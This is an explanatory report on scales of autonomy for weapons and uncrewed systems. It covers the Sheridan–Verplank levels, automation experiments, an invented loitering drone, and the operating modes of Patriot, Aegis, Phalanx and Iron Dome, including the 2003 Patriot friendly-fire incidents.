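# Levels of autonomy for weapons and uncrewed systems

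## What levels of autonomy are and what they are used for

A level of autonomy is a rank on an ordered scale that shows how a person and a machine divide a task. At the bottom the person does everything, and at the top the machine does everything without telling anyone. Most real equipment falls in between, where the machine offers suggestions, acts once a person has approved, or acts unless a person stops it. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known scale, which has ten levels, in 1978. Engineers, armed forces and scholars have written many others since. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, usually write "level of automation" instead.

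Much of this work concerns uncrewed systems, which older sources call "unmanned". An uncrewed system consists of a vehicle with no person aboard, its control station, and the links between them. Missile defences and other weapons can also carry out parts of a task without a person, and writers on weapons have borrowed the engineers' scales or made their own.

### Autonomy, supervision and the division of work

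Engineers call a machine autonomous in a given function when it performs that function without a person's input at that moment. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, describes autonomy as a capability that makes "a particular action" of a system automatic or, within programmed boundaries, self-governing. A system can therefore be autonomous in one function and not in another. A drone may hold its altitude by itself and still need a pilot to steer it, so it is confusing to ask whether the drone as a whole is autonomous.

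Philosophers also use "autonomy" to mean a free agent's capacity to make its own choices. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, warn against confusing this sense with machine autonomy. They argue that machines execute processes and do not make decisions in any way that matters to ethics or law. They also see no firm line between "automatic", "automated" and "autonomous" machines, and prefer a sliding scale. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, report that the literature generally treats autonomy as a spectrum.

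Autonomy is also different from intelligence. A landmine has no computer, yet once laid it explodes under whoever steps on it, with no operator involved at that moment. A chess program can beat any human player but may have no physical effect until someone moves the pieces. A scale of autonomy ranks machines by how much they do without a person, which is little indication of how well they do it.

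Most uncrewed vehicles work under supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and monitors progress while a computer controls the vehicle from moment to moment. For example, an operator might mark five points on a map and tell a drone to fly through them. The autopilot measures the drone's position and attitude many times a second, compares them with the plan and moves the control surfaces to correct any error, without input from the operator. The operator watches the track on a screen and might move the third point if the weather worsens.

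According to the Defense Science Board, human operators supervise all autonomous systems "at some level", and the software embodies the limits on what people have delegated to the computer. This is true, but "at some level" covers very different degrees of control. An operator who watches live video and can call off an attack is supervising. A commander who set the search area before launch and then lost contact has also set limits, but can no longer intervene within them. Supervision that allows intervention requires a working link, a display the operator can understand, and enough time to react.

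Two phrases from the military debate describe how closely a person supervises a machine. With a person "in the loop", the machine waits for approval before it acts. With a person "on the loop", the machine acts without waiting for approval, but the person can intervene. If the person does nothing, only the machine with a person on the loop will act.

A level of autonomy is, in effect, a short label for one way of dividing functions between a person and a machine. Engineers call the decision about how to divide them function allocation. Each choice has drawbacks. A computer that plans routes will quickly find efficient ones in situations its designers expected, but it may fail in others. A human planner copes better with surprises, but needs training and pay, and gets tired. The Defense Science Board found that designers had often made such choices implicitly, without examining the effects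 on eventual users or staffing costs.

### What an ordered scale can tell

Levels of autonomy form an ordinal scale, which ranks systems but doesn't measure the distance between ranks. A system at level 7 does more of the task without a person than one at level 4, but it is meaningless to call one system "twice as autonomous" as another. The step from level 4 to level 5 may be a small change to a display, while the step from level 5 to level 6 may remove a person's veto over an attack.

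Geologists' scale of mineral hardness works the same way. It ranks minerals only by which scratches which. Diamond has rank 10 and corundum rank 9, but diamond is several times harder in direct laboratory measurements.

Level numbers only put the levels in order, so averages and differences depend on which numbers are chosen. Suppose fleet A has two drones, at levels 2 and 8, and fleet B has two drones, both at level 6. The averages are 5 and 6, so fleet B looks more autonomous. But if levels 8, 9 and 10 were renumbered as 20, 21 and 22, the order would stay the same and fleet A would average 11, while fleet B would still average 6. Fleet A would then look more autonomous, although no drone had changed. Comparisons of rank stay true under any renumbering that keeps the order. For example, fleet A contains the highest-ranking drone, and both drones in fleet B rank above the lower one in fleet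 A.

An ordered scale also requires that any two systems can be ranked, which is usually possible for a single function but may not be for several. For example, one vehicle might find its own way across country but fire only when a person tells it to, while another might need a person to steer it but fire by itself at anything that sets off its sensor. The first is more autonomous in driving and the second in firing, so ranking them overall requires someone to decide how much each function counts, and that decision comes from outside the scale. Lundgren and Wood deal with this by defining a weapon as having autonomy "of level n" in "functions x, y, z", which requires whoever uses the definition to specify both the level and the functions.

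### Four uses of levels

People use levels of autonomy for at least four purposes, and a scale that serves one of them may serve another badly. Lundgren and Wood make the more general point that whether a definition is good depends on what someone wants it for. Their example is Newton's mechanics, which is wrong for atoms but still the right tool for most engineering.

The least demanding use of levels of autonomy is to describe a design. For example, an engineer can use a level number to quickly tell a colleague that a new autopilot proposes a route and the operator accepts or rejects it. The scale doesn't need to be precise, because the colleague can ask what the number means.

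Levels are harder to use for setting requirements. A ministry buying a vehicle must state what it wants in terms that can be tested, such as "The vehicle shall return to base without operator input when it loses its communications link." The Defense Science Board already considered this function proven in 2012. "The vehicle shall have level 6 autonomy" can't be tested until the buyer and the maker agree which functions the level covers and in what terrain and weather the vehicle must reach it. Planners also use levels as a roadmap, with a low level for the next few years and a higher one for later. This assumes that a higher level is worth having, which may not be true for some functions.

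Analysts who compare systems must decide whether to rate what a machine can do or what its users let it do. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a family of drones made by the American company Anduril. The drone can carry out the entire mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop". Yet in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive described an operator who must make the final decision on each attack, which puts the person in the loop. One analyst could rank the Altius near the top of a scale for its capacity and another could rank it near the middle for its use, and both would have the facts right. A comparison between the Altius and a rival drone means little unless the analyst has rated both on the same basis.

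The fourth use is to draw legal limits. A state or a treaty might permit machines to track targets but forbid them to attack without a person's approval. A rule that bans everything above a certain level requires only that the levels be ranked, not that the distances between them be known. The limit must be sharp, though, because money and freedom of action depend on which side of it a weapon falls. Governments know this when they choose their words. Lundgren and Wood recount that the British Ministry of Defence once reserved "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". The ministry declared in the same document that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any, which committed it to very little under such a demanding definition.

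### From finding a target to judging the result

One needs a list of a weapon's functions to say which are autonomous. Armed forces commonly divide targeting into six steps, informally called the "kill chain": find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A person, a machine or both together can perform each step.

To find is to detect something that may be a target, such as a warm shape on an infrared image. To fix is to establish where it is and, as well as the sensors allow, what it is. To track is to follow it as it moves, so that its position stays current. To target, the fourth step, is to decide whether and how to attack. Someone judges whether the object is a lawful and worthwhile target, chooses a weapon, considers who else is nearby and obtains approval. To engage is to use the weapon against that target. To assess is to judge whether the attack worked and whether to repeat it.

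A single step can contain several jobs. Lundgren and Wood point out that finding may mean gathering data, interpreting it or flagging objects as hostile, and a machine might do any or all of these. They add that where autonomy occurs in the sequence matters as much as how much of it there is. They worry much less about a machine that follows a vehicle a soldier has already identified than about one that finds the vehicle and hands it to a soldier to follow. In the second case, the soldier starts from the machine's classification of the vehicle.

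The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (DoD, 2023). Hepworth and colleagues call this the most commonly cited definition. "Select" corresponds roughly to the fourth of the six steps, though a machine can select only a target that it or someone else has already found. A weapon that finds, fixes and tracks targets by itself is not autonomous under this definition if a person selects the target.

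The definition only separates weapons that meet it from those that don't, and many kinds meet it. Lundgren and Wood include missile interceptors, missiles that home on radar emissions and even landmines. Much of the appeal of levels is that they can distinguish between these weapons.

### An example drone

This report applies the scales to an invented model of loitering drone. A loitering drone is a small aircraft that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes.

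The example drone flies a set route to a 10 km by 10 km area and searches it for 30 minutes. Its onboard image classifier, a program trained on pictures, scores each vehicle in view by how closely it resembles a tank. The drone marks the vehicles classified as tanks. While the radio link works, an operator must confirm each target before the drone attacks, and can abort the attack until three seconds before impact. If the link fails, the drone attacks the vehicle with the highest score, provided that score is above a preset threshold.

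Real drones come close to this. Just Security reports that earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could pursue a target after losing the data link, and that the drones Ukraine sent against Russian airfields in June 2025 could adjust their flight path without a signal from the pilot. In both cases a person had selected the target, whereas the example drone selects a vehicle itself after the link fails, possibly one that no operator has seen. The most similar real drone is the V2U, a Russian loitering munition that reportedly can perceive, select and engage targets without operator control.

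A person still shapes what the example drone does without its link by choosing the square, the half hour and the score beforehand. But a lorry at 40 km/h crosses the square in 15 minutes, so whoever approved the mission may know little about what is on the ground by the end of the search. The preset score is also a weak safeguard. It sets how closely a vehicle must resemble a tank by the program's measure, and a burnt-out wreck or a tractor under a tarpaulin might pass.

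The drone's level of autonomy depends on whether it is rated by how it operates with the link up, when it proposes targets for a person to approve, or by the most it can do alone, which is to pick out a vehicle and destroy it. One could also rate each function separately, since the drone flies and searches by itself in either case and only who decides on the target changes. A jammer on the ground can switch the drone in mid-flight from needing approval to choosing targets itself, with no change to its design or orders.

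## The ten levels of Sheridan and Verplank and the four-stage model

Sheridan and Verplank developed their scale for underwater work. By the 1970s divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and commercial divers in the North Sea were dying at an alarming rate. Crewed submersibles could go deeper, but a pressure hull and life support made them expensive. A cheaper option was the teleoperator, a remotely controlled vehicle with cameras, thrusters and often a mechanical arm.

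Teleoperators were clumsy, though. The operator worked from a video picture, often of muddy water, and the arm had little of the dexterity or touch of a human hand. Vehicles without a cable also had a delay. Radio barely penetrates seawater, so these vehicles communicate by sound, which travels through water at about 1,500 metres per second. If the vehicle is 3 km away, the operator sees the effect of a command at least four seconds after giving it.

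According to a report by the Naval Ocean Systems Center, a US Navy laboratory that was developing an arm for a free-swimming submersible, the Office of Naval Research sponsored Sheridan's work on this problem at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) is a 188-page review of the whole subject, from propulsion and control stations to programming languages and theories of how people supervise machines, and the ten levels take up one table in it.

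Sheridan's group didn't think anyone yet knew how to build a fully autonomous robot for one-off jobs on the seabed. They wanted to add modest computer aids to teleoperators and leave the planning to a person. One laboratory system could take a nut off a bolt. The operator placed the gripper on the nut, pressed a button to record the position, and then entered commands to grip, turn 180 degrees and pull. If the arm met more than a set resistance, the nut was still on the thread, so the computer went back and turned it again. Otherwise the nut was free, and the computer returned control to the operator. The operator could also stop the arm or take over at any time.

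A designer of such a system has to choose how much of each decision to hand to the computer, and the ten levels list the options. The group had no quantitative theory behind classifications of this kind, but valued them as an aid to thinking about design. The list does not imply that a higher level is better.

### How the levels differ

The 1978 scale applies to a single decision, such as which side an underwater vehicle's arm should approach from to pick up a lost instrument. Its levels differ in who works out the options, who selects one, who starts the action, and what the computer tells the person.

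At level 1 the operator thinks of the possible approaches, selects one and gives the order, and the computer only moves the arm. At level 2 the computer works out the approaches and the operator selects from them. At level 3 the computer also suggests one, which the operator can ignore. At level 4 the computer selects an approach by itself, and the operator decides whether to use it. The arm stays still at all four levels until the operator starts it.

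At level 5 the computer selects an approach and starts the arm if the operator approves. At level 6 it selects an approach, announces it, and starts the arm unless the operator objects. The operator is "in the loop" at level 5 and "on the loop" at level 6.

From level 7 upwards the computer does the whole job, and the levels differ mainly in whether it tells the operator what it did. At level 7 it always reports, at level 8 it reports only if the operator asks, and at level 9 only if it decides that the operator should know. At level 10 the computer also decides whether the job should be done.

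Reports from the computer are valuable in underwater work because much of the work can be repeated. An operator who learns that the arm has dropped the instrument can send the arm back to try again. It made sense for Sheridan and Verplank to devote several levels to reporting, although none of those levels gives the person any say before the computer acts.

### The 1978 and 2000 wordings

Most later writers copy a more briefly worded list from *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, which Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000. This list also has ten levels and runs in the same direction, but several levels differ. The table paraphrases both lists.

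| Level | 1978 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything up to the point where the computer carries out the action | The computer gives no help, and the person makes all decisions and takes all actions |
| 2 | The computer works out the options | The computer offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | The computer works out the options and suggests one | The computer narrows the options to a few |
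| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the person may or may not take | The computer suggests one option |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and informs the person in plenty of time to stop it | The computer allows a restricted time for a veto, then acts |
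| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always reports it | The computer acts, then always reports it |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports it only if asked | The computer reports only if asked |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and reports it only if it decides to | The computer reports only if it decides to |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job and whether to report it | The computer decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

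The definition of the scale's lowest level changed between the 1978 and 2000 versions. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) describes the lowest 1978 level as one where the person carries out the process until the computer takes over to execute the decision. That description fits a drone that goes exactly where its pilot steers it while a computer moves the control surfaces. The 2000 definition fits this drone badly, because the computer is giving some help.

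The change at level 6 matters more for weapons. A missile defence might announce its target and fire two seconds later unless the crew press a button. It would meet the 2000 definition, since two seconds is a restricted time. It would arguably not meet the 1978 definition, since few people would call two seconds "plenty of time", and no other level on the 1978 list fits it. Neither list gives a minimum number of seconds.

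Later copies have added to the confusion. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, presents the 2000 wording as the Sheridan–Verplank levels. Slides from GSAW (2020), a workshop on ground systems for spacecraft, credit the 1978 report and follow its order at levels 2 to 4, but describe level 1 as having no automation. In a table for air traffic controllers on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, the computer ranks the options by priority at level 3. "Level 3" can therefore mean that a computer suggests one option, narrows the options to a few, or ranks them all, depending on which list the writer copied.

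Shneiderman mainly objects to the scale's single dimension, which implies that people must lose control as automation increases. Shneiderman argues that good design can provide high levels of both human control and automation. The Defense Science Board had gone further in 2012 and advised the Pentagon to stop using levels altogether. Researchers still use the list. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) applied it to software in which a person and a computer explore data together, and found only five of the ten levels in practice. At the highest of these five, the system acts by itself and informs the user.

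### Four stages, each with its own level

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had a larger purpose in 2000 than rewording the list. The original levels describe how a person and a computer reach a decision, but computers also do a great deal before and after a decision. The three researchers therefore divided a task into four stages:

1. acquiring information, for example by pointing a sensor or filtering what it picks up;
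2. analysing the information, for example by combining several readings into one estimate or predicting what will happen next;
3. choosing an action;
4. carrying out the action.

Each stage has its own level of automation. On a ship that might collide with another, radar can detect the other vessel automatically, and a computer can work out how close the two will pass. The computer might then recommend a new course, or the captain might choose one unaided. Either the helmsman or the autopilot can then make the turn. A ship with automatic radar, automatic prediction and a captain who decides everything has high automation at the first two stages and none at the third. On the 1978 scale it would be at level 1 for the choice of course, the same as a ship whose crew do everything with binoculars and a chart.

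The ten-level list was written with the third stage in mind and suits it best. "The computer allows a restricted time for a veto" makes sense for choosing a ship's course but hardly for a radar sweep. The researchers described levels for the first two stages more loosely. A low level of information acquisition might mean moving a camera as an operator directs, a middle level might mean highlighting certain objects, and a high level might mean hiding every object the computer classifies as irrelevant. Hiding objects is a strong form of automation even if the operator makes every later decision, because the operator can't choose to act on an object they never see.

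The model also gives designers a procedure. They first pick the stages to automate and a provisional level for each. They then judge how that arrangement would affect the operator's mental workload, situation awareness (knowing what is going on and what is likely to happen next), complacency, and skills, which can fade through lack of practice. Parasuraman and colleagues made these effects the primary criterion. If the arrangement passes, the designers consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision or action would be. If the answer is unsatisfactory, they go back and change the levels.

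The procedure can rule out levels of automation that are too high or too low, but it doesn't produce a single correct level. Designers still have to weigh a lighter workload against poorer awareness. The researchers' main example was air traffic control, where they favoured high automation of the first two stages if it was reliable enough, and low automation of high-risk choices.

### Experiments on performance, workload and awareness

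The primary criterion depends on evidence about how operators perform at different levels. In one of the best-known experiments, reported in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Mica Endsley and David Kaber had 30 people control a simulated system that changed over time. They split the task into monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and implementing it, and gave these functions to the person, the computer or both in various combinations. The automation failed several times, and the person had to take over.

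During normal operation, people benefited most when the computer carried out the actions. But when the automation failed, they recovered worse if they had not been carrying out actions themselves. Having the computer select the option lowered workload and raised situation awareness, but improved performance only slightly. Performance was significantly worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did it alone, so teamwork between people and machines does not always help.

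One simulation with thirty people can't settle the matter, and other experiments gave conflicting results. In 2014 four researchers in Germany and the United States pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a design as more automated if it had a higher level at the same stage, automated a later stage, or did both. They had no way to rank high automation of an early stage against low automation of a late stage, but none of the 18 experiments required that comparison.

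The team measured the relationship with Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings. For each experiment, they compared every pair of designs to see whether the more automated one also had the higher score. Tau is +1 if this is true of every pair and −1 if the reverse is true of every pair. Three designs make three pairs, so if the more automated design scores higher in two pairs and lower in one, tau is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. The table gives the average tau across experiments.

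| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after a complete breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation went with better routine performance and worse recovery. The results for workload and awareness are much less certain. Both averages are close to the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the results varied between experiments. Awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, rose in two and didn't change in four. Workload fell in six, rose in two and didn't change in four. Endsley and Kaber's experiment is one of the two in which workload rose with the overall degree of automation, even though workload fell when the computer did the selecting. A single ranking of "more" and "less" automation can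 hide an effect that depends on which function the computer takes over.

The most useful result for designers concerns the step from the second stage to the third. Six of the experiments compared a computer that helped people understand a situation with one that also helped choose or carry out the response. The average correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery from a breakdown, but at most four of the six measured recovery, so the second figure rests on very little data. The researchers still advised keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever recovery is a serious concern. They also rejected the popular idea that a medium level of automation is best, because they found no level below which automation brought benefits without drawbacks.

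Endsley and Kaber place the damage to recovery where the person stops implementing actions, while the pooled results place it earlier, where the person stops choosing them. Both are consistent with letting computers gather and analyse information while a person stays active in the rest of the task. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) provides similar evidence from an experiment in which pilots who kept control of weapon release responded faster to a monitoring task than pilots with full automation.

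It is less certain that any of this applies to experienced crews. Of the 18 pooled experiments, 14 used students and only three used experts in a realistic simulation. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that models of this kind may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that researchers should study the problems of real workplaces instead of constrained, artificial tasks. The evidence from cars has also been uncertain. Vasta and Biondi (2025) undertook a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, because earlier findings conflicted. Some studies had found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

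The direction of the main trade-off seems fairly well established to me only for novices in laboratories. Its size in a trained missile crew is unknown.

### Why recovery gets worse as routine work improves

The same change can make people perform both better and worse, partly because the two measurements are taken at different times. While the automation works, the score reflects the combined performance of the person and the computer, which is quick and consistent in the cases its designers expected. After a breakdown, the score reflects only the performance of the person, who has to take over a task in progress.

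Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic account of why that person is badly placed. It argues that automating an industrial process may "expand rather than eliminate" the problems with its human operator. Designers automate what they understand and leave the operator to deal with abnormal conditions, which are often the hardest part of the job. The operator now meets these conditions with less practice and less knowledge of what the process has been doing. People are also poor at watching a reliable machine for hours.

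Choosing actions helps people keep track of a situation. Psychologists have found that people remember material better if they produced it themselves than if they only read it, and the 2014 team suggested that choosing actions has a similar effect. An operator who has picked the last ten courses for a ship knows roughly where it is and why, while one who has watched a computer pick them may have to work this out from the display after an alarm sounds. Automation bias adds to the problem, since an operator who tends to accept the machine's suggestions may not notice that it has failed.

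Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends heavily on how often the automation fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operator working by hand makes 20 errors in 1,000 tasks. With automation, the operator and computer together make errors in 0.5% of tasks when the computer works, but the operator gets half the tasks wrong when it fails. If it fails in 10 of the 1,000 tasks, there are about 5 errors in routine work and 5 in failures, half as many in total as by hand. If it fails in 100 tasks, the total is about 55. Automation and manual work produce the same number of errors at around 30 failures.

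An armed force may not know which of these cases it is in. Peacetime trials can underestimate failure rates in war, when an enemy jams radio links and disguises vehicles. The operator may also face many failures at once.

### The example drone on the ten levels

While the link is working, the example drone is at level 5 in both wordings for the decision to attack. The operator's power to abort the attack resembles the veto at level 6, but the drone also needs approval before it attacks. The scale has no separate level for a machine that needs approval and can still be vetoed after receiving it.

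With the link lost, the drone is at level 10, though only by elimination. Nobody can veto the attack, which rules out level 6. The drone can't report the attack, as level 7 requires, nobody can ask it for a report, as level 8 requires, and it doesn't decide whether to report, as level 9 requires. The 2000 wording of level 10, in which the computer ignores the human, describes the result well enough but not the cause, since the drone would wait for the operator if it could. The 1978 wording captures the drone's decision whether to attack at all, which it makes by comparing the best score with the preset threshold.

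If the maker adds a small transmitter that always sends one message, "attacking this vehicle", but can't receive a reply, the drone drops three levels, from 10 to 7, and still destroys the same vehicle. The operator of an underwater arm can use its report to correct a mistake, but the drone blows itself up in the attack, so its report can't save anyone in the vehicle and can affect only what people do next.

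In the four-stage model, losing the link changes the level of automation at only one stage, the choice of action. In the pooled experiments, automating this stage did the most harm to operators' ability to recover when the automation failed. Those operators could still take over, but if the drone's classifier mistakes a tractor for a tank after the link is lost, nobody can correct the error.

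## Operating modes in Patriot, Aegis and other air defences

The example drone's level of autonomy changes when someone jams its link, but the crew of an air defence system can change its level deliberately. They do this by choosing an operating mode, a setting that determines which steps the system takes by itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists the American Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx systems among weapons that can select and engage targets by themselves under defined conditions, and reports that such weapons have existed for decades. Air defences gained this ability early because missiles arrive quickly and sometimes in large numbers. Some proposals for legal limits on autonomous weapons exempt air defences for the same reason.

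Patriot is the best system for studying how operating modes work, because the US Army's manual for it is public and two fatal mistakes in 2003 led to several inquiries.

### How Patriot's modes divide the work

Patriot fires missiles from the ground at aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its basic unit, the battery, has a radar, up to eight launchers and a control station in a cabin on a truck. According to the U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), the control station is the only part of the battery with people in it during a battle. Two operators sit at display consoles. One starts and monitors engagements, and the other makes sure the battery doesn't attack friendly aircraft. A third person handles communications. A battalion headquarters with similar consoles coordinates up to six batteries.

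An engagement begins the same way in both modes. The radar searches its sector, and when it detects an object the computer opens a track, a running record of the object's position and movement. The computer classifies the object, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile, partly by how it flies. The battery also sends a coded radio query known as IFF, "identification friend or foe", which equipment on friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The track then gets a label such as friend, unknown or hostile. Crews can set identification to automatic or manual, separately from the engagement mode. Finally, the computer ranks the most threatening targets in a "to-be-engaged queue", which both operators can see.

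In semiautomatic mode, an operator must select a target, usually from the top of the queue, and press a button to engage it. In automatic mode, the computer works through the queue without waiting for an operator. If it can't engage the first target immediately, it may take the next. The operators mainly watch, but they can override the computer or engage other targets themselves.

After the order to engage, the two modes are the same again. The computer sends a launch command, the launcher runs through an automatic countdown, and the radar guides the missile towards the target. An operator can still abort the missile in flight. According to the U.S. Army manual, turning off the radar's transmissions also destroys any missiles in the air.

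For the decision to fire, semiautomatic mode is at level 5 on the ten-level scale, because the computer proposes a target and a person approves it. Automatic mode is at level 6 in the scale's 2000 wording, because the crew have a limited time to object. In both modes, the computer gathers and analyses most of the information.

Firing depends on the launcher's status as well as the engagement mode. Each launcher can be on standby or ready, and it can fire only when it is ready.

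| Engagement mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semiautomatic | Nothing fires | A missile launches when an operator engages a target |
| Automatic | Nothing fires, but the computer keeps selecting targets | A missile launches at the next eligible target unless an operator stops it |

When the system is in automatic mode and the launchers are on standby, a single order to ready the launchers also lets the computer fire at whatever it has selected. None of the ten levels describes this arrangement, in which a person has to give the order but doesn't have to approve the targets.

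People also shape automatic engagements long before they happen, by entering the places to defend, the areas where particular firing rules apply, and the criteria for identifying targets when they set up the system. Headquarters normally sends batteries their shared settings by data link, so a crew in automatic mode may be supervising engagements based on criteria that someone else chose.

According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), the contractor's engineers adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years, recalls learning this from one of the engineers. Safeguard was meant to fight at the edge of space during a nuclear war, when few friendly objects would be in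 the way and mistakes would matter less, whereas Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among aircraft.

The Army at first advised Patriot crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews had to engage Iraqi ballistic missiles that flew too fast for a person to handle each step. Hawley heard several reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war. The Army still came to rely on automatic mode after the war, and it reduced the training and experience of its crews.

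### Settings in Aegis, Phalanx and Iron Dome

Aegis links the radar, computers and missiles of US Navy cruisers and destroyers. Crews write rules in advance, called doctrine statements, that describe which tracks count as threats. A statement might cover anything that approaches the ship fast and low from a certain direction without answering an identification friend or foe (IFF) query.

The crew also choose how much the computer may do on its own against a track that fits a statement. Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) lists four settings. In "manual", a person directs each engagement. In "semi-auto", the computer works out how to hit the target and a person decides whether to fire. "Auto SM" automates more of the process, but a person must still act before the ship launches a missile. "Auto-special" is the only setting in which the ship fires unless someone stops it. A separate fire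 inhibit switch can block launches in every setting, much as standby does for a Patriot launcher.

P. W. Singer's *Wired for War* (2009) gives a different list of Aegis modes, including a "casualty" mode in which the system does whatever seems best to keep the ship from being hit. Scharre's list has two automatic modes, and only one requires a person to fire, so an outsider who hears only that an Aegis ship was in an automatic mode can't tell whether a person had to fire.

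Phalanx is a rapid-firing gun with its own radars, which ships use as a last defence against missiles. In automatic mode it searches, tracks, determines whether an object threatens the ship, fires, and checks whether it has hit. In manual mode it recommends firing and an operator gives the command. A missile at 300 metres per second covers the last 1,500 metres in five seconds, so a crew that wants protection from a surprise attack has good reason to choose automatic mode.

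Phalanx classifies objects by their movement and doesn't use identification friend or foe (IFF), which creates a risk of friendly fire. In February 1991 the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that confuses radar, to protect itself from an Iraqi missile. The nearby frigate USS Jarrett had its Phalanx in automatic mode, and the gun fired at the chaff and hit the Missouri.

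Iron Dome, Israel's defence against short-range rockets, also automates the earlier choice of which rockets to treat as threats. Its computer predicts where each rocket will land and normally ignores those it expects to fall on open ground. Published accounts generally describe an operator who approves the interception of the rest, often within seconds. The operator can veto a launch but is unlikely to notice if the computer has wrongly ignored a rocket.

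### The Tornado, March 2003

On the night of 22–23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to its base, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's inquiry.

The battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, heading straight for them. They sent an IFF query and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide and fired in what they believed was self-defence. FlightGlobal reported that they hit the Tornado from 25 km away.

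The inquiry found mistakes in many places. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered types from around the world, not only those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent. The aircraft's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery could also have queried a simpler, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

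The published summary lists all this but not the engagement mode. It describes the battery as "operating autonomously", here meaning without a full connection to headquarters. FlightGlobal reported this as "autonomous mode", which readers could easily mistake for the automatic engagement mode.

There is some evidence that the battery was in automatic mode. Hawley writes that after the Tornado was lost, commanders put launchers on standby so that batteries could "remain in automatic engagement mode" without firing. The Ministry of Defence, however, states that the crew launched the missile. Both may be right, since an operator can engage a target by hand in automatic mode. The public evidence doesn't settle whether an operator launched the missile by hand or let the computer launch it.

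Sources also disagree about how much time the crew had. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals, such as the time from the first warning and the time from the completed classification, but neither source explains how it got its figure. Either way, the crew had little chance of discovering the truth from their own display. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command's investigation found that they had followed the rules and had not been negligent.

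### The F/A-18, April 2003

The launchers were put on standby so that commanders could check again before anything fired. On 2 April, with this precaution in place, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Hawley gives the fullest account of the incident. Electromagnetic interference between radars produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer in charge at battalion headquarters, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The officer either didn't know the batteries were in this mode or forgot under pressure.

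There was no ballistic missile to hit. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type of Patriot missile that switches on its own radar seeker as it nears the target, and the seeker found the F/A-18, which happened to be in the area. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

So a person made the launch possible and the computer started it, but nobody had decided to attack that target. In the table above, the order moved the system from the bottom left cell to the bottom right.

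The official findings placed more emphasis on the operators' actions. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that two batteries had misidentified the aircraft as an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. The public summary didn't specify which procedures. It took more than 20 months to appear, according to a Washington Post article preserved by the AI Incident Database.

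An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this unfair. He argues that the board judged the officer with hindsight and that the crews in both incidents did what the Army had trained them to do. The two accounts can both be true, because an officer can miss a chance to abort a missile in a system that makes such a mistake likely.

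After the second incident, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, began requiring batteries to get specific permission for each engagement, even in self-defence. This greatly increased human control without a change of operating mode. The rule was impractical against ballistic missiles, which often arrive before anyone can obtain permission, but no more of them came.

### What the Pentagon and Hawley found

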